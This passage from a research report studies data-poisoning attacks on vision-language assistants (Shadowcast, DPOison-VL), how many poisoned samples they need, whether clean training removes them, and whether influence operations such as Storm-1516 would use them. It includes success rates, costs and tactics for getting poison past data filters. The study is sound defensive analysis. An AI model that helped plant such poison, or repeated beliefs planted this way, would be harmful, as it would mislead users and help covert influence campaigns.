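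People may still believe false claims about food, though. Danry's team describe an earlier experiment in which participants relied too heavily on an AI system's advice about healthy food choices. When the researchers limited access to the advice, so that participants had to think for themselves, participants relied on it less. A wrong answer would be more believable for an ambiguous meal, such as a salad with a creamy dressing or a bowl of granola, than for a hamburger and fries.

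The picture could help or hurt the attacker. People who read a headline or a political message had nothing to compare it with, while a sighted user can look at the plate and notice that the broccoli the assistant described isn't there. But when the assistant describes the food correctly and only misjudges it, the accurate details might make the wrong opinion more believable. If the assistant correctly mentions the sesame seeds on the bun, the user may assume it judged the meal carefully too.

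For a blind user, the assistant's answer may be the only description of the plate, so experiments that use text alone match this situation more closely. Even then, the user often knows something about the meal from ordering the burger or smelling the fries. The danger is greater with an unlabeled package or somebody else's cooking, where a wrong answer about the contents could matter more than a wrong opinion about how healthy the food is.

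Based on these experiments, a poisoned answer would probably convince some people, especially about things they can't judge for themselves. The experiments don't show how many people would change their minds about a hamburger.

### Why other models can't stand in for readers

Testing the answers on simulated readers would be cheaper, and other studies have had models persuade other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had ten models try to change another model's opinion. The models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second test, they tried to manipulate the other model's vote, with success rates from 65% to 94%.

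These figures are not evidence of how people would respond. About half of the people in Moore's experiment barely changed their opinions, while the simulated opinion changed nearly every time. How easily a model is persuaded also depends on its training. Liu and colleagues used records of how people behave to train a small model to resist persuasion, and its average change of opinion fell by 62%.

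Moore and colleagues compared simulated and real participants. A language model rated how human each participant's conversation and changes of belief seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored about 65. A simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs scored 81, so better stand-ins may be possible. But the ratings came from a language model rather than people, and a simulator that seems human may not predict what people will believe about a photograph. Simulated readers could help a researcher find confusing questions before a study, but the study itself needs real participants.

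### An experiment that would measure belief

In the basic design, every participant sees the same photograph of a hamburger and fries and the question "Is this healthy?" Half read the clean model's answer and half read the poisoned model's. Everyone then rates how healthy the food is from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the effect of the poisoning.

The number of people needed in each group is:

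n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much people differ. The other two numbers set the acceptable risk of error. With z₁ = 1.96, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, and with z₂ = 0.84 it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For a 5-point difference and a standard deviation of 25:

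n = 2 × (2.80)² × 625 / 25 = 392

So the experiment needs about 390 people per group, or 780 in total, far fewer than in the British experiment. If the poisoned answer moved ratings by 26 points, as a wrong verdict with a reason did for false headlines, about 15 people per group would be enough. These estimates assume a standard deviation of 25, which a small pilot study should check. Ratings of a hamburger might vary less, because most people already think it is unhealthy.

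A single photograph could be unusual, so the researchers should use many, each with the answers the two models actually gave. Picking the most convincing answers would exaggerate the effect. If the study includes only answers in which the attack succeeded, the researchers must multiply the measured effect by the attack's success rate. In Jian and Yang's tests at the lower poison rate, InternVL3.5-8B called junk food healthy 48.5% of the time. At that rate, a 5-point effect among people who read such an answer would average about 2.4 points across everyone who asked.

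Participants should also see several other photographs with correct answers, so that the assistant seems about as reliable as it would in normal use. The researchers should not tell them beforehand that the study is about false answers, but should correct the false claims afterward. Besides the average, the report should give the share of people who rated the meal as more healthy than unhealthy, since a few large changes and many small ones can produce the same average.

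Extra groups could answer some of the questions above. One group could see the photograph with no answer, which would show how much of the difference comes from the false answer and how much from losing the true one. Another could read only "Yes, this is healthy", to measure what the reasons add. Each group needs about 390 people to detect a 5-point difference from one other group.

Testing whether seeing the photograph protects people would take a larger study. Half of the participants would read the answers without the photograph, giving four groups. The researchers would then compare the effect of poisoning on people who saw the photograph with its effect on people who did not. Chance variation in all four averages adds up, so detecting a 5-point gap between the two effects would take about 780 people per group, or more than 3,100 altogether.

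Measuring whether the belief lasts is harder still. If 40% of a 5-point effect remained after a month, as with the British conversations, the researchers would need to detect a 2-point difference. That takes about 2,450 people in each group, not counting those who fail to return for the second survey.

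## How many poisoned samples it takes, and whether more training removes the effect

Published attacks on image-reading assistants have worked with between 30 and about 600 poisoned samples, but only in small training sets. An attacker could need thousands to poison a much larger set if the number required grows in proportion to the set's size, but would need no more if that number is fixed.

### The published counts

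Xu and colleagues prepared 200 to 300 poisoned samples for each Shadowcast task. They added between 5 and 200 of these, chosen at random, to the same 3,500 clean samples to see how the number of poisoned samples affected the success rate. The table gives the main results for Shadowcast and for DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang's attack on preference tuning. Exposures are the number of poisoned samples multiplied by the number of passes through the data.

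| Model and task | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Passes | Exposures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Trump and warning light | 3,500 | 30 | 0.9% | 1 | 30 | over 60% in both |
| LLaVA-1.5, Trump | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% | 1 | 50 | over 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5, warning light | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% | 1 | 50 | over 80% |
| MiniGPT-v2, all four tasks | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% | 2 | 100 | over 50% |
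| Qwen3-VL-2B, Trump | 12,283 pairs | 246 pairs | 2% | 2 | 492 | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, traffic light | 12,283 pairs | 246 pairs | 2% | 2 | 492 | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, car color | 12,283 pairs | 614 pairs | 5% | 2 | 1,228 | 66.5% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the first few dozen poisoned samples produced most of the effect. With 50, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on the Trump task, so another 150 could add at most five percentage points.

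Xu and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5 with pictures they had prepared using other models' encoders. Success generally rose as they added more of these pictures, but it did not rise consistently on the junk-food task when the pictures were prepared on MiniGPT-v2. So an attacker whose encoder differs from the target model's can't count on more pictures to make up for the difference.

Preference tuning seems to take more poisoned samples than instruction tuning, but the two attacks also used different models, so we can't tell from the table whether the training stage explains the difference.

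### Samples, pairs and pictures

A Shadowcast sample is one altered picture with one text, so 50 samples are 50 pictures. Jian and Yang instead count preference pairs, and one photograph can appear in several pairs with different answers. For the Trump task, they built 1,195 candidate pairs from 277 photographs of Biden, then kept the pairs with the largest predicted effect, regardless of which photographs they came from. The 246 pairs could therefore come from 246 photographs, or from about 57 if each photograph supplied the average of 4.3 pairs.

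The clean data also reuse pictures, with only 5,392 across 12,283 pairs. If every poisoned pair came from a different photograph, there would be 4.6% as many poisoned pictures as clean ones, more than twice the published 2% rate. A reviewer who checks pictures would then find poison more often than that rate suggests. Jian and Yang also altered the picture separately for each candidate pair, so the reviewer might notice several near-copies of one photograph.

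An attacker also has to plant more poisoned samples than will reach training, because developers filter their data and often use only part of it. If a developer takes a random tenth of a public data set, an attacker who wants 50 poisoned samples in training must plant about 500.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poisoned text is lost before pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, which uses text from the web. They simulated posting comments on webpages and tracked how many survived text extraction and filtering. A comment on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into training. Collections of captioned pictures are filtered differently, so the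 0.13% doesn't apply to them, but an attacker would still have to allow for some loss.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The original instruction set for LLaVA-1.5 has about 665,000 samples, 190 times as many as the clean samples Xu and colleagues used. If 50 poisoned samples are enough for a set of any size, an attacker would need to poison less than 0.01% of a set this large. If the attacker needs the same 1.4% share as in the smaller set, that would take about 9,500 poisoned samples.

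Computing time would not prevent an attack with 9,500 altered pictures. Xu and colleagues took 86 seconds to alter each picture on one graphics card, so 50 pictures would take a little over an hour and 9,500 would take nine or ten days. Getting a developer to accept that many captioned pictures of Joe Biden would be harder.

Fifty poisoned samples could matter even among 665,000, because models train on small batches and each sample in a batch changes the weights by about the same amount however many other batches there are. Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 128 samples at a time, so training on 3,550 samples took 28 updates to the weights, and about 23 of these would have included at least one poisoned sample. With 665,000 clean samples there would be about 5,200 updates, and nearly every poisoned sample would fall in a different one. The poisoned samples would change the weights by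 about the same total amount in both runs. The larger run adds thousands of updates without poisoned samples, and the effect of those updates depends on what the clean samples show.

A simplified version of Jian and Yang's proof makes this more exact. Let K be the number of poisoned samples and p the average push each one gives toward the false answer. Let N be the number of clean samples and h their average push back toward the true answer. If R is the total push needed to overturn the model's original preference, the attack succeeds when:

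K·p > R + N·h

This version ignores how the gradients change as the model learns, and assumes the developer makes the same number of passes through a larger training set. If the clean samples have nothing to do with Trump, h is zero and the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, just over R/p. If a constant share of the clean samples shows Trump with the right name, N·h grows with the training set until R hardly matters, so the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the set.

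The next table shows this calculation with invented values. The calculation assumes that 50 poisoned samples are enough when no clean sample covers the concept, and that each correct sample cancels one poisoned sample.

| Clean samples that correctly name the concept | Poisoned samples needed among 3,500 | Poisoned samples needed among 665,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | about 117 |
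| 1 in 1,000 | about 54 | 715 |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 6,700 |

The first three rows are hard to tell apart in a small experiment because they differ by only about four samples in a set of 3,500, compared with hundreds in the large set.

A model that already names Trump correctly learns almost nothing from another correct photograph of him, but the same photograph produces a larger correction once the poisoning begins to change the model's answer. A training set with many correct photographs of Trump would therefore counteract the poisoning more strongly as the attack progressed. This makes it more likely that attacks on well-covered concepts need a fixed share of poisoned samples.

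The rule could also help explain why the benchmark failed to make a model call cars bananas. Given the values in the table, the attack, which used about 200 poisoned samples, would fail if more than 150 of the 20,000 clean samples correctly showed cars.

### What happens when the training set grows

The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents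 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to visual instruction tuning. The attack made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

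However, the clean data in these experiments did little to counteract the attack. The trigger phrase did not appear in ordinary text, so the model could not learn a different response to it from clean documents. The fine-tuning data did include harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, but Souly and colleagues added exactly one for each poisoned example. As the clean set grew, only the amount of harmless material increased. In the formula, h was close to zero, the case where a fixed number of poisoned samples should be enough. Trump's face is different because ordinary training data can contain photographs of him with his name.

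Graf and colleagues' experiments are closer to implanting a false belief, because they used no trigger. They mixed short texts favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the pretraining data of five models. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They report the poison as a share of the training text, and multiplying that share by the amount of text gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words). Each row of the table compares two models that received about the same amount of poison, but it made up ten times as large a share of the training text in one as in the other.

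| Poison tokens, approximately | Smaller model and poison share | Shift in preference | Larger model and poison share | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
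| 5.2–6.0 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

The shifts in each row differ by no more than five points, even though the share differs tenfold. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which received 20 times as much poison. The amount of poison therefore predicts the effect better than its share does.

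This comparison has weaknesses. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. The shift also levels off at around 20 points, so the last two rows might look alike under almost any rule. More importantly, the clean models favored the chosen company 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance, so there was no firm preference to overturn. Shifting a near-even choice should take less poison than making a model misidentify a president it recognizes.

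A document in one study is also not equivalent to a sample in another. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues repeated only 40 short texts per experiment, so reaching the same number of tokens would take thousands of insertions. A Shadowcast caption is also short, but it comes with a picture chosen to have a particular effect on the encoder, which a word count doesn't measure.

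Another experiment without a trigger used far fewer samples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added 10 poisoned samples to 1,000 clean ones and tuned 12 text models for six passes. The poisoned samples taught the models to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year into one kind of writing, such as a poem based on a title. In the most effective setup for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. The average success rate across all setups was 38.8%.

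A poem that mentions Guatemala doesn't state anything false, so this experiment measured a writing habit rather than a false belief. The main experiments always used 1,000 clean samples, so they can't show whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned samples (10) or their share of the data (1%). The clean tasks also didn't overlap with the targeted one, so nothing in the data directly opposed the attack.

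Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, planted three kinds of visual trigger in LLaVA, using a training set of 3,000 samples. At a poison rate of 1%, or about 30 samples, the three attacks succeeded 57% to 100% of the time. At 0.1%, or about three samples, all three had a success rate of zero. Three samples might be too few in a set of any size, so this result doesn't establish a minimum share, or show that 50 samples would fail in a set of 665,000, where their share would be even smaller than 0.1%.

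Of these experiments, only those by Xu's team and by Jian and Yang measured false answers about unaltered pictures, and neither team varied the amount of clean data. For a person whom the tuning data rarely name, the evidence suggests that an attacker would need much closer to 50 poisoned samples than to 9,500, perhaps a few hundred. For hamburgers or cars, which are common in everyday photographs, the attacker might need thousands. A direct test would keep the same 50 poisoned samples and make the clean set a hundred times larger, once with no photographs of Trump and once with correctly named photographs of him making up a constant share of the set.

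### What raises or lowers the number

Correct samples protect the model only if they contradict the false answer. The caption "a hamburger and fries on a tray" contradicts a description of the meal as broccoli, but doesn't indicate whether the meal is healthy. Training on many ordinary food pictures might therefore stop the poisoned model from describing vegetables that aren't there, but do little to stop it from calling the hamburger healthy. If so, an attacker would need fewer samples to distort the model's judgments than its descriptions.

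Coverage might also explain why car colors were harder to attack than traffic lights. Jian and Yang's clean data included more than 5,000 pairs built from picture descriptions, and descriptions of street scenes probably mention the color of a car more often than the state of a traffic light. But they did not count these mentions, and car colors may be harder to attack for other reasons.

The model's earlier knowledge also matters. In the video game task, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer about half the time, so the poisoning had less to change. Getting the model to misidentify Trump should be harder. *Layer of Truth* (2025) treats as an open question whether repeated misinformation can overwrite facts that a text model already knows. It also suggests that predicting the next word may amplify a plausible, repeated falsehood.

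Models may learn a false answer more easily if it is already familiar. Sun and colleagues made models repeat one fixed word or phrase, and the attack tended to work better with those that are common on the web, such as "1997", than with rarer ones, such as "Guatemala". The correlation was modest, and they tested only four words or phrases. If the same is true of names, "Joe Biden" would be easier to teach as a false answer than the name of a little-known local politician.

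Each extra pass through the data repeats both the poisoned samples and the correct ones. In the formula, K·p and N·h both grow with the number of passes, while R stays the same. Longer training should therefore help an attacker overcome what the model had already learned, but not the correct photographs in the same data. The number of passes also does not determine success by itself. MiniGPT-v2 was trained on each poisoned sample twice and LLaVA-1.5 only once, yet Xu and colleagues report higher success on LLaVA-1.5 for both Label Attacks.

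Poisoning takes fewer samples when their text is consistent, but the text does not have to be identical. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the 10 poisoned samples mentioned seven different years. The models learned the general pattern and produced an average of 39 different years, most of which were not in the samples. This attack succeeded 77.9% of the time. When the samples named various people instead, the attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% when they all named the same person. Shadowcast's captions for healthy food are similar to the samples with different years, because they describe various meals while making the same argument.

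In Sun and colleagues' tests, mentioning the chosen word five times in a sample instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. With one mention per sample, average success fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts. The number of samples is therefore a poor guide to the poison's strength unless their length and wording are also known.

The way the developer trains the model can matter even more. Sun and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They think LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher for LoRA, which could account for much of the gap. Shadowcast and DPOison-VL were both tested with LoRA, so a developer who trains all the weights might have less to worry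 about, unless the lower success rate was only due to the smaller training steps.

Routine changes to the training pictures can also raise the number of poisoned samples an attack needs, but developers can't rely on them to prevent an attack. After Jian and Yang randomly resized or cropped the poisoned pictures, the Trump attack reached about 90% success with 368 poisoned pairs (a 3% poison rate). The traffic-light attack reached a similar level with 491 pairs (4%), compared with 98% success from 246 pairs without these changes. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files kept success on the car-color task low even at higher poison rates, but it did not stop the Trump attack. Shadowcast also remained effective after compression in three of its four tasks.

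### Whether more training removes the effect

To test whether the attack would fade with more training, Jian and Yang trained Qwen3-VL-2B for five passes instead of two, at a poison rate of 8% (about 983 pairs). The Trump and traffic-light attacks were strong by the second pass and stayed stable through the fifth. Success on the car-color task peaked at the second pass, then declined moderately but remained high.

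The poisoned pairs stayed in the data throughout this test, so the model trained on them again in every pass. The test also used four times as much poisoned data as the main Trump experiment, and the learning rate fell almost to zero by the end, so late training could do little to strengthen or weaken the effect. The result shows that a developer can't expect to weaken the poison's effect by repeating the same data, but the test didn't cover switching to clean data.

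Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data removes the effect in text models. They planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack worked almost every time at the start, and its success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

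False preferences faded more sharply in Graf and colleagues' models, which were pretrained on poisoned text and then instruction-tuned on clean data. The table shows how much of the shift remained at the highest poison rate, 0.1%.

| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean instruction tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
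| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The larger models generally kept less of the false preference. If that trend continued, almost nothing would remain in a model the size of a current assistant, but the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. Part of the drop may also come from the test, because Graf and colleagues questioned the tuned models in a chat format that the poisoned text didn't use. A model could have kept the preference without showing it in the new format.

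*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports more lasting effects. It also tested comparisons without a trigger, about facts as well as products, and the models still consistently favored the attacker's choice after the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. A separate attack, which used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, survived that training even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. Souly and colleagues consider the overall evidence inconclusive on whether poison survives this training.

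These results differ from Jian and Yang's largely because poisoned pairs that remain in the training data counteract any recovery. When the model shifts toward the right answer, it fits those pairs less well, so the next pass over the data shifts it back. Consistent with this, Jian and Yang found that their estimates of how much further each selected pair could shift the model fell after training, as they should once the model has learned those pairs. Once the developer removes the poison, training no longer counteracts the recovery, and even small changes toward the right answer can add up.

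A false belief and a trigger should also fade at different speeds. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so they can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, when training on other examples changes the same weights. Any correctly labeled photograph of Trump can directly correct a false name for him. If the later data contain no such photographs, the false name may be about as resistant to correction as a trigger.

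Many developers follow instruction tuning with preference tuning, so a model poisoned by Shadowcast could well be trained on clean preference data before release. Neither Xu's team nor Jian and Yang tested this sequence. Jian and Yang's clean preference data consist of picture descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, which would probably do little to make the model identify Trump correctly again. A few dozen correctly captioned photographs of Trump might do much more, but the developer would first have to know which person the model was misidentifying.

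A developer who doesn't know which concept was poisoned could retrain on a broad set of clean data and hope that it covers that concept. According to Zhang and colleagues, most existing defenses for vision-language models with backdoors retrain the model on clean or filtered data. They say this takes a lot of data and computing, and often makes the model worse at the task the developer tuned it for.

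## Whether an influence operation would choose this method

An influence operation is a covert, organized attempt to change what a public believes. Poisoning an assistant's training data is one of many methods its operators can choose. They can also post a fake video, publish articles for assistants to find, or alter a picture and wait for users to upload it. In October 2026, a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate appeared in the answers of three widely used AI tools within about a day, without anyone having to alter the tools' training data.

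### The false accusation against James Talarico

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted videos of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee. The man falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at a San Antonio middle school. The accusation included one true detail, that Talarico had taught at the school from 2011 to 2013.

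The account used the name of a real former student, and the fact-checking site Lead Stories telephoned him the next day. He said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student*, 2026). He suspected that someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page to make what he called "very bad AI". An automatic detector rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The lip movements did not fully match the sound, and the man's body and the background hardly moved.

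The video spread despite its poor quality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for one post. Both Talarico figures may overstate the real audience, because fake engagement could have raised them. Fake engagement produces the view counts of a second Russian bot network that Meduza describes, Matryoshka, whose clips can gain 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts.

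Researchers at Clemson University and the companies Graphika and Alethea connected the videos to Storm-1516, a disinformation operation with links to Russian military intelligence. In the previous election cycle, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results, although the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September.

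No developer could have collected the video, retrained a model on it and released the result in a day, so the claim must have reached the answers through a live search or the question itself. A question about whether someone has been accused already contains the accusation. Once a fake account has made that accusation, answering only "yes" is literally true but badly misleading. A careful answer would have added that the accusation came from an unverified video. The irrelevant citations in AI Overview suggest that the wording of the question may have influenced the answer.

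There was also very little reliable information for a search to find. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on October 21 and found no matching reports from established outlets. Researchers use the term "data void" for this kind of gap, where people are already asking about something that no reliable source has covered yet. The gap shrinks once fact-checks appear, so an error that depends on it may last only hours or days.

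### What poisoning would offer an operator

An operator wants a falsehood to reach many people at the right moment, from a source they trust. It should also be cheap to spread and hard to trace.

Poisoning's main advantage for an influence operation is the trust users place in the assistant. The Council on Foreign Relations describes how Russian operations have relied for years on other people's credibility. In 2016 they used an invented person to place articles on real alternative news sites. In 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 they secretly paid prominent American influencers. An assistant's answer is in one respect more useful than these methods, because it responds to the user's own question and involves no stranger whose motives the user might doubt. A poisoned answer also comes from the model's weights, so the user may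 have no cited pages to check, as they would if the assistant had searched the web.

The likely reach is harder to judge. The attack needs no trigger and affects ordinary users, but only those who ask about a picture of the chosen concept. The expected number of false answers is:

F = P × N × s

P is the chance that enough poisoned samples get into the training data, N is the number of times users ask the released model about such a picture, and s is the attack success rate. Suppose P is 10%, N is 100,000 and s is 80%. The operator can then expect 8,000 false answers. If s is only 16%, the operator can expect 1,600, and it would take about 53 million questions to produce as many false answers as the Talarico video had viewers in a day.

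An assistant's answer is more useful to an influence operation than a single view of a post, because a person who asked a question will probably read the reply, while many viewers scroll past a post. But few people need to ask an assistant who Donald Trump is. They are more likely to ask about a local candidate or an unfamiliar uniform, and each of those subjects gets relatively few questions.

The clean-label requirement also limits what the operator can say. Poisoning is poorly suited to accusing someone of an invented crime, because the accusation would have to appear in the text, where a reviewer could read it. Storm-1516's story about Talarico, for example, would not fit this method.

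Timing is a more serious problem. Storm-1516 released its video during early voting, but an operator who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the data, tune the model, test it and release it. This usually takes months, and the developer chooses the release date. An operator aiming at the November election would have had to choose the target and prepare the pictures long before, perhaps before the parties had chosen their candidates. The delay matters less for a subject that stays in the news for years, such as an army's conduct or a product's safety.

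A poisoned model's false answer would last longer than one that depends on a data void, because it stays in the weights until the developer changes them. But a developer who learned of it could block the answer within days and remove the poisoned samples before the next release. If nobody noticed, the samples could remain in a public data set and poison later models too.

Computing would cost little. Jian and Yang needed about 600 hours on high-end graphics cards for their main results, which covered several models and tasks. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $1,800. Hiring skilled staff and getting poisoned examples into the training data would cost far more. By comparison, Storm-1516 needed only a crude video, some details from a Facebook page and a social media account.

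The method also seems to offer deniability, because a wrong name in an assistant's answer can pass for an honest mistake. But Storm-1516 does not appear to value this much. Investigators have linked the group to interference in the United States, Germany, Hungary and France, and it used nearly the same kind of false accusation against Talarico as it had against Walz. Exposure did not stop it, so it has little reason to accept months of delay to hide its role better. An operator with more to lose from exposure, such as a company or a friendly government, might accept the delay.

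### Not knowing which model will learn from the samples

An operator who plants samples in a public data set may not know which model a developer will train on them. This is a problem for DPOison-VL, the preference-tuning attack. When Jian and Yang reused their Qwen3-VL-2B pictures on three other models, the attack succeeded less often in the car, traffic-light and Trump tasks. The top row of the table shows the original model.

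| Model that learned from the samples | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, for which they prepared the pictures | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

The hidden changes had some effect on every model, but in the Trump task, the other models gave the false answer only about a sixth to a quarter as often as the original model.

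Despite these low rates, the other models may still be vulnerable to poisoning. When Jian and Yang prepared car pictures for Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 15.0% for pictures made on the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. Belonging to the same model family did not help the attack transfer much. InternVL3.5-1B, from a different family, gave the false answer more often than Qwen3-VL-8B in all three tasks.

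The traffic-light results are the exception, with a success rate of 41% to 59% on an unknown model. That would be serious in a product that describes street crossings to blind people, but it is less useful to an influence operation, whose subjects are more often people and events. The one task that involved a person transferred poorly, and many assistants refuse to name people in photographs, which would reduce the effect further.

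At a success rate of 16%, an assistant asked about several photographs of Trump would usually name him correctly and only sometimes call him Biden. The error would look like an ordinary mistake, which helps hide the attack, but a user who saw both answers would have less reason to believe the false one.

These figures come from preference tuning. Shadowcast, the earlier attack on instruction tuning, kept more of its effect when Xu and colleagues prepared its pictures with a model other than the one under attack. But all of the tests used open models, so they don't show how well the samples would work on a large commercial assistant with secret weights.

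An operator can avoid the problem by targeting a developer known to adapt a particular public model. But the assistants with the largest audiences mostly run on private models, so the operator has to choose between a model that is easy to attack and one that many people use.

The samples also have to survive the developer's selection of data. The 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimated for a web comment aimed at pretraining data combines three steps. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters. Multiplying these gives the estimate:

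0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An operator can raise the chance to about 4% by posting only on pages that accept comments. Buying advertisements would not work, because the extraction tools never collect the text of ads.

Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of having a language model rewrite the text developers collect. Rewriting removed the signal from artificial-looking poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Ordinary propaganda in plain sentences is therefore more likely to survive than odd-looking text.

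### Whether operators write for chatbots on purpose

Researchers disagree about whether operators already fill the web with text to influence chatbots, or only benefit when a chatbot finds their material. This matters because an operator who plans for chatbots is closer to considering the chatbots' training data.

The case for deliberate seeding rests largely on a network of websites called Pravda. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that the ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from this Moscow-based network, and concluded that it had "infected" Western AI tools. Decode39 reported that the network consists of nearly 300 sites that pose as legitimate news outlets. It also covered a NewsGuard test of the free version of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The test used ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from Iranian ones. One false claim was that Human Rights Watch had reported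 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. The claim began with a Russian influence operation, and 11 Pravda sites repeated it.

Copying a claim across many sites makes the claim easier to find in a search and can make it look as though several outlets have confirmed it. That would help mislead chatbots, but it is also an old way of misleading search engines and people, so you can't tell the intended audience from the copying alone.

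A website that posed as an American think tank is clearer evidence of intent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an August 2026 *Guardian* report that described the site as an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The site published a hundred reports in nine days, none with a named author. They ran to more than half a million words, and 73 of them appeared within two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts.

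Almost no one could read at that pace, so the volume fits a plan to reach machines. The payment also shows that a government may spend a large sum on this kind of work, although some of the money may have gone to other services. It does not show that any chatbot changed its answers.

Sceptics argue that chatbots repeat falsehoods mainly where reliable coverage is missing. In 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on known Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sources. The researchers found little evidence of deliberate manipulation and considered these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, the better explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations is similarly cautious about the Talarico case and says that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. In the previous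 decade, search engines also returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little authoritative coverage.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two sides ask their questions. An earlier NewsGuard audit, from 2024, found much higher rates. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each. Of the 570 answers, 152 repeated the false claim and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, a total of 32%.

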